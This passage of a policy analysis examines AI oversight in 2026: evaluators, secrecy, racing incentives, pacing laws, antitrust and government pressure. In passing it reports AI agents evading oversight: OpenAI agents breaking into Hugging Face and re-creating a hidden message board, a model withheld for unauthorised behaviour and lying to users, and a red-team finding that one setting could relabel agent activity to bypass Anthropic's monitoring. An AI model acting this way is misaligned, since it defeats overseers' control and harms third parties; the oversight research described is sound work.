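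If the case came under SB 53, Korbak's conversations with METR would probably help him less than his internal warnings, because the law protects reports to a manager. He would still have to show that he had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific danger the law covers, and that his warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

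Casar said he would send OpenAI a demand for transparency, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November. From January, a Democratic-led House committee could therefore go further and subpoena the investigation file.

In their letter, the researchers urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from its work with outside auditors. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes their request for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A company research leader replied in a memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. Written rules would be the easiest sign of that agreement to check. Without them, cautious employees might refer every question from an evaluator to a lawyer.

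### Evaluators who stay

Several proposals would place evaluators inside the company instead of sending them on a short visit. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) suggest giving evaluators much the same access to systems, staff and documents as the employees who assess risk. The evaluators would check whether the company's monitoring catches misbehaving agents, whether agents can get round their restrictions, and whether models' aims remain acceptable throughout training and use.

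An early trial suggests that such access can reveal problems that outside testing would miss. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of its system for monitoring agents. The employee found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's activity so that it bypassed the monitoring. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. METR could do this work without harm occurring first, whereas the OpenAI investigation began after Hugging Face had become a victim.

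Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside AI companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has committed to an ongoing arrangement with similar limits on redaction. Altman has also promised evaluators access similar to that of employees. These are commitments by the companies, which can still choose the evaluators and end the arrangement.

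Compliance audits more narrowly check whether a company has followed a particular set of rules. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety framework requirements. In Congress, a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require audits twice a year, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). It would also suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, so Illinois could lose its own requirement. Embedded evaluators could go beyond such audits by reporting that a company's promises were too weak, even if it had kept them.

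### Who appoints, pays and listens

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Who hears the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement with METR | METR, from donations; OpenAI provided model access | OpenAI, then the public after redactions |
| Embedded team proposed by Charnock and colleagues | The developer, by agreement | Open, but with no significant commercial ties and no payment that depends on the result | Developer's safety lead and board; the public each quarter; government in serious cases |
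| Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The commission, mostly from fees on the industry | The commission, which publishes inspection reports |

Evaluators funded by donations don't need direct payment from the company they are investigating. METR relies on donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But donations may not pay for permanent teams at every developer. If a company pays its evaluator directly, the evaluator has a reason to keep the company happy. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, rotate between assignments and wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed. These rules would help, but the company would still decide which evaluators to invite back.

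The nuclear model separates payment from the choice of inspector. AI developers could likewise pay a fee to a regulator, which would appoint the evaluators and set their terms. This would answer most of Casar's objection without requiring taxpayers or donors to cover the cost. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the White House was weighing a partly similar idea, a watchdog for AI models based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, charges them fees and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

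Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board, and to government only if the company's own arrangements have failed. They warn that a direct route to government could make developers less willing to host evaluators voluntarily. That is a good reason for caution while companies can refuse evaluators. A law that required companies to accept them could also require an immediate report to the regulator when evaluators found an imminent danger, such as agents that had disabled their own monitoring.

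Legislators would need their own access to the evaluators, because a regulator can also withhold bad news. The law could let a committee call the evaluators to testify, in private if necessary, and protect them from being sued for breach of confidence. Committees could then ask what a company had redacted and whether the redactions were justified. METR's agreement with Anthropic largely prevents it from answering those questions in public.

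## How secrecy, scarce expertise and competition limit oversight

OpenAI withheld the logs of the Hugging Face break-in from House members, and Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from a public report. A fair-minded official might accept both companies' reasons. It is hard for public bodies to examine such material without spreading it, and to find people who understand it before it goes out of date.

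### Sharing secrets with officials

American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that gave its training methods to a committee that could publish them might lose both that protection and its lead over competitors. The risk has some precedent, since MPs published Facebook's internal emails in 2018 while a Californian court still had them under seal.

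Companies have also withheld facts that are neither dangerous nor valuable, such as who at OpenAI classified its models, and when. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to separate such facts from real secrets. A company would record each important safety decision before acting on it, including who made it and who objected. A supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would read a summary naming the person responsible. The company could withhold details only for a stated reason and period, and could never hide that the record exists.

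Parliaments already handle secret information when they oversee intelligence agencies. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee questions the agencies in private, then publishes reports without the sensitive passages. The weakness is that the Prime Minister has to clear each report first. The committee sent its report on Russia to Downing Street in October 2019, and the public did not see it until July 2020. Under a similar arrangement, AI companies could propose redactions by a fixed date, and an independent official could decide which to accept.

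A private briefing can give a legislator secret information that they cannot evaluate. In July 2003, after a classified briefing on a surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and felt unable to judge what he had heard because he could not consult his staff. A senator who read METR's unredacted report on Anthropic would have the same problem without a specialist to advise them.

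### Paying for expertise

These specialists are expensive. In 2025 AISI advertised its most senior technical posts at up to £145,000 a year. That June, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Very few people get such offers, but ordinary engineers at frontier developers also receive shares that can be worth much more than a civil service salary.

Some people accept lower pay to do this work for the public, and AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, but it still cannot match the companies' scale. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work within a few months and is now moving more than 100 others. AISI took three years to hire about that many. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over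 five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, about 20 times CAISI's budget.

A public body can scrutinise AI developers without spending as much as they do, because checking an explanation usually takes less work than producing it. A regulator can require a developer to document and demonstrate its tests, then have its own specialists examine the parts that look weak. It still needs enough skilled people to recognise those parts, and the EU AI Office has too few. A fee on developers, like the one that will fund New York's new office, could pay for higher salaries.

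### Matt Clifford and the revolving door

Governments and AI companies recruit from the same small group of people, so an official who helps write a policy may later lobby on it. Matt Clifford, for example, advised two prime ministers and wrote Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan. In September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, in charge of its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to continue chairing the research agency ARIA.

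According to McDonald, officials knew about Clifford's new job at Anthropic from 31 July. In August they agreed safeguards with the department's most senior civil servant. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and the company could not gain from information he obtained through ARIA. The public learned of the appointment on 2 September. Chi Onwurah called it a "clear conflict of interest" on 4 September, and Clifford decided to resign two days later. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford said he did not want his new role to become a distraction (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*).

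ARIA funds research and does not regulate Anthropic, so the main danger was that the company would gain money or information, and the safeguards addressed both. But much of ARIA's work involves AI, and a chair who left the room whenever it came up would miss a large part of the job. The safeguards also could not remove what Clifford already knew about the government's thinking. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, says in Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες* that such knowledge gives a company a huge advantage.

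Clifford is one of several people to make this move. The former deputy prime minister Nick Clegg joined Meta in 2018, the former chancellor George Osborne went to OpenAI, and Rishi Sunak took advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic. Lord Booth-Smith, who answered MPs' questions for Anthropic in October, had been Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street.

Banning specialists from leaving government for industry would probably do harm, because they might then refuse to work in government. A waiting period before they could lobby former colleagues would let their inside knowledge go out of date. In Clifford's case, officials could also have published their conflict assessment with the appointment. After officials had spent a month on the arrangement in private, MPs heard about it and their pressure helped end it within days. McDonald has since asked his officials to look at strengthening the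 department's process.

Outside evaluators also have ties to AI developers. The American Conservative points out that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May suggests that this connection has not made it lenient. Accenture's contract is a more direct concern because the company being evaluated pays Accenture.

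### Inquiries and model releases

Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei contrasts their slowness with the progress of AI models, which in four years went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Anthropic's launches show how much faster AI developers can move than the bodies that scrutinise them. It launched models on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November 2026, about 35 days apart on average. The table shows how many launches at that rate would take place in the time needed for various kinds of scrutiny.

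| Process | Length | Launches at one every 35 days |
|---|---|---|
| California's subpoena to OpenAI, until the lawsuit | 47 days | About 1 |
| Commons business committee, from letters of invitation to report | 57 days | About 2 |
| METR's study of research at Anthropic | 78 days | About 2 |
| FTC study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers | About a year | About 10 |
| European Commission's case against X, until the fine | Two years | About 21 |

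This record covers only one company over one autumn, and some of the launches were modest updates. The pace is faster across the industry. In August, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson described near-weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

Slow scrutiny can still be useful if it examines a company's practices. OpenAI's agents set up their message board again in July because the weakness that had allowed it in May was still there. An inquiry into how OpenAI isolates its tests would have remained relevant even if OpenAI had replaced every model between those months. A two-year investigation into whether one model is safe would be mainly of historical interest by the time it finished.

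Officials can also save time by deciding in advance what will trigger a stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by a set amount, so nobody has to debate the decision during a panic. They also want developers to publish how long each model takes to build and how long it takes to check. If building times kept falling and checking times did not, legislators would know that checking was falling behind.

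### Why a careful developer might still rush

Companies could solve much of the time problem themselves by waiting for tests to finish. A small example from game theory, with illustrative figures, shows why they may not, even if they take the danger seriously.

Developers A and B have each finished a model. Each can release it now or wait three months for more testing. If they release at the same time, they split the market's $2,000 million profit equally. If one releases first, it takes $1,500 million and the other gets $500 million. Each rushed release also costs both developers an average of $200 million, because a serious accident would damage trust in the whole industry.

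If both wait, each therefore earns $1,000 million. If both rush, expected accident costs of $400 million each reduce that to $600 million. If only A rushes, A earns $1,500 million and B earns $500 million before expected accident costs of $200 million each, which leave A with $1,300 million and B with $300 million.

| Profit in $ million | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 1,000; B 1,000 | A 300; B 1,300 |
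| A rushes | A 1,300; B 300 | A 600; B 600 |

If B waits, A earns 1,300 by rushing and 1,000 by waiting. If B rushes, A earns 600 by rushing and 300 by waiting. Rushing earns A 300 more in both cases, and B faces the same choice. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both rush and earn 600, although each would earn 1,000 if both waited. A promise from B to wait would not change A's decision, because A gains by rushing whether or not B keeps its word. The table leaves out the harm an accident would do to everybody else.

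Now suppose the law requires the tests, and a regulator can fine a developer that skips them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, the EU's ceiling. For a company with turnover of $20 billion, the largest fine is $600 million. If the regulator detects a skipped test with probability *p*, the expected fine is 600 × *p*. Waiting pays when this is more than the 300 gained by rushing:

600 × *p* > 300, so *p* > 0.5

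The regulator therefore has to catch more than half of all offenders and fine each one the maximum. If the fine arrives two years later and the company discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, the maximum fine is worth about $496 million today, and the chance of detection has to exceed 60 per cent. If a bigger head start gave the first developer to release $1,900 million of the market, rushing would be worth $700 million more than waiting. That gain is larger than the maximum fine, so the fine would not deter rushing even if detection were certain.

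A regulator may instead be able to threaten to close a market to the developer. Suppose it imposes a one-year ban in a market that provides $5 billion, a quarter of the developer's turnover. At a profit margin of 20 per cent, the developer loses $1 billion, so waiting is more profitable once the chance of detection is above 30 per cent. Detection is also easier if a company must file its test results before it can sell the model, because selling without filing them plainly breaks the rule.

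| Penalty for rushing | Cost to the developer | When waiting pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 1% of turnover | $200 million | Never |
| Fine of 3% of turnover | $600 million | Detection above 50% |
| The same fine, two years later | About $496 million | Detection above 60% |
| A year's exclusion from a market with 25% of turnover | $1,000 million | Detection above 30% |
| A year's exclusion from a market with 5% of turnover | $200 million | Never |

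The last row matters for a country like Britain. A developer that would lose only $200 million by giving up a market will rush even if it is sure to be caught, and that country's customers will go without the model.

Real developers release models repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than the example suggests. Each could wait for as long as the other did, and rush from then on if the other cheated. A developer that cheated would gain 300 once and lose 400 in every later round. With these numbers, the threat deters cheating if a developer values each round at least 43 per cent as much as the one before. But each developer has to be able to find out whether its rival ran the tests, which gives companies their own reason to want outside evaluators at each other's offices.

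### Developers ask for a slower pace

In July 2026 a group of 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter, reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to help develop the means to pace AI research across the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

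In June, Amodei asked for compulsory testing, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. On 12 September he went further and called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives could make AI's risks more acute. It proposed embedded evaluators, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him.

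This fits the example, since a developer that cannot safely wait alone should welcome a rule that makes everybody wait. But a company that is ahead would also welcome a rule that makes it harder for others to catch up, so self-interest could also explain the same behaviour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The details of a rule are a better guide to its purpose than the motives of its supporters. A requirement that applies only to very capable models and very large companies does little to block a start-up.

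The companies also wanted different rules. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. The White House accord of 29 September then left the industry to police itself. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) reports that Trump was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or what it could do.

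### Two decisions to hold back

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra although nobody forced it to. Fladgate reports the company's explanation that it had to balance the model's persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. A model that lies to users is also a bad product, and OpenAI was giving up only an update, with GPT-6 Astra still on sale. The decision can still fit the example, in which a developer waits without any law once the accident costs it bears from its own rushed release rise from $200 million to more than $500 million, the value of the head start. The cancellation shows that a company will stop when stopping is in its own interest, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if the danger fell mainly on other people.

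On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will delay further if its safeguards are not ready in January.

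Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, tried to model the effect of the delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The company is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland's model predicts that keeping this up would delay AI that can do all AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that the 14-day wait, though less publicised, could matter more.

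Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives a sceptical account of Anthropic's announcement of a delay. Outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the new one, so they cannot check that the delay happened. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it was delaying by more than a month, and it still launched new products on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the essay appeared, although index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason. The investor document is some evidence for the delay, because a false statement in it could have legal consequences. Anthropic did slow something down, but at a stage when doing so lost it few immediate sales.

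Anthropic may have made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year. Amodei said in October that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. He thinks such choices can start a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and those companies then take more interest in the practices. In the example, a reputation for caution would have to be worth more than $300 million to change a developer's choice. This could work for cheap precautions, but it is less likely to work for longer delays.

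Investors press AI developers not to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that, over eleven months, Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing, much of it through multi-year commitments. A company with bills of that size needs new products to sell. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than occasional decisions to slow down.

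### What a law on pacing would require

Amodei's second essay proposes a law requiring developers to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and to accept embedded evaluators. A government agency, or testers it licensed, would examine the models, and officials could block training as well as release. More capable models would have to meet higher safety and security standards. Developers would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors. Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum, with states free to be stricter in most areas.

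The waiting period would help most with the shortage of time, because examiners would be sure of at least two months before the next generation of models began to benefit from the one they were examining. Lifland's group estimates that the waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland supports it but wants a longer wait and limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. He also thinks officials need the power to block models, even though using it would involve disputed judgements, because otherwise companies would weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

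The investor David Sacks calls such a regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices known for long queues for driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that models would have to wait for approval while China's would not. An understaffed regulator could cause such delays. A deadline for each review would reduce them, but if a model went on sale automatically when the deadline passed, a company would have reason to answer the regulator slowly. The countdown should therefore pause while the regulator waits for the company's documents.

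Congress may return to the subject in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders want a bill but expects the White House to respond coolly.

### The quarrel over an antitrust waiver

If both developers in the example would be better off waiting together, they might agree to do so, but in the United States that agreement could be illegal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, may forbid. A separate law on joint research offers only partial protection. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) had raised the same problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause.

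Amodei therefore asked the government for an antitrust exemption, a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Ferguson replied the following week that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. According to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he worried that the regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies cooperate. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules under a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

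OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also weakened the case for an antitrust waiver when he said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need one. Several antitrust experts agreed, citing an earlier official statement that competitors may share information about cybersecurity.

Much of this disagreement comes from failing to distinguish sharing safety information from agreeing to delay releases. Telling a competitor about a security flaw is probably lawful already, but it does nothing to stop either company from rushing. Agreeing not to release a model before March would slow them down, but it is much closer to what a cartel does. By October, companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This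 request went well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay and gave Ferguson more reason for suspicion.

A law that required every frontier developer to wait would avoid most of the problem. The companies would not need to agree on anything among themselves, because they would be obeying a public rule that outsiders could challenge and legislators could change. A waiver makes more sense as a temporary measure if Congress cannot pass such a law. It could cover only safety, expire after a fixed period and require officials to attend the meetings.

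OpenAI and Anthropic have also been negotiating a binding agreement to look for weaknesses in each other's models. Fladgate reports that it would cover only models already on sale, so the testing would come too late to affect the decision to release them. Elon Musk had proposed that rivals test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the skills to do this, but each would learn what the other was about to launch and might gain from finding a reason to delay it.

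### Competition with China

Governments face the same choice as the two developers. An American president may accept that faster development is dangerous and still fear that a slowdown would give China the lead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times criticised the proposal as an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly.

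How much delay the United States can accept depends on its lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Six weeks would use about a quarter of a six-month lead, or an eighth of a twelve-month one. A 90-day wait would use half of a six-month lead if China did not slow down at all. Competition with China is therefore a weak argument against a few weeks of testing and a much stronger one against a long pause.

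Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei believes slower, careful development can make the risks very small, and he rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause first, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed.

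Rival countries have accepted inspections before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI agents for an attack, but it would not let either country check how the other trains its models.

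Governments could also put pressure on developers by controlling access to advanced chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight could accumulate the chips needed for frontier training, and that countries without a certified system of regulation could not import them. Losing access to these chips would be at least as serious for a frontier developer as losing a large market. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, which suggests that this is already happening to some extent.

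### American pressure and withheld products

Nearly all the developers that European and British officials want to question are American. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, according to Newsit. In December 2025, weeks after the European Commission fined X, the US State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law behind the fine, and on four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

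Such pressure means the Commission has to weigh a fine's effect on safety against possible retaliation over trade or security, which have nothing to do with the company's conduct. Meanwhile, the company can hope for Washington's help. The Commission has not given in so far, and it sent OpenAI and Anthropic binding questions despite the objections. A case based on harm to European organisations would be easier to defend, so the Commission's questions about whether the break-ins had affected any are useful politically as well as legally.

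Companies can also withhold products. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU a forthcoming Llama model that handled both images and text, because it found European regulation unpredictable. A company cannot escape the AI Act by moving its head office. American states have more reason to worry about relocation, and California made OpenAI promise to stay in the state as part of the company's 2025 restructuring.

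A regulator's leverage over a developer depends heavily on the size of its market. OpenAI changed ChatGPT in 2023 to get back into Italy, which was a valuable market by itself, and other European regulators might have followed Italy's. Britain could strengthen its position by accepting the same test reports as the EU. A developer would then need less extra work to serve British customers, and would give up a larger combined market if it refused.

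### The Pentagon as customer and overseer

Governments also buy AI, which can compromise their oversight. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a government may regulate companies it depends on for its own operations. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how this dual role can affect a company's safety rules.

In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract with the US Department of Defense, and Claude became the first frontier model cleared for the government's classified networks, according to Fudan University. Anthropic's two conditions were that nobody could use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation goes further than cancelling a contract, because it can also keep a company's products out of other contractors' work for the department.

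Courts have disagreed about the government's conduct. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the designation still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

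The government has a serious argument that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a general cannot depend on a tool whose maker might object during an operation. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But British MPs had wanted developers to have that kind of control when they asked whether companies could withdraw a dangerous model. A developer that gave up this control to satisfy a military customer would find it harder to respond if the model began to behave unsafely.

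After what happened to Anthropic, other developers may hesitate to insist on a safety limit that a powerful department dislikes, because the government that buys their models also tests them through CAISI and investigates them through the FTC. Officials may also hesitate to penalise a supplier they cannot easily replace. Congress could reduce both risks by giving safety oversight to an agency that buys nothing from the companies. It could also write the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, so that companies and departments would not have to negotiate them in contracts.
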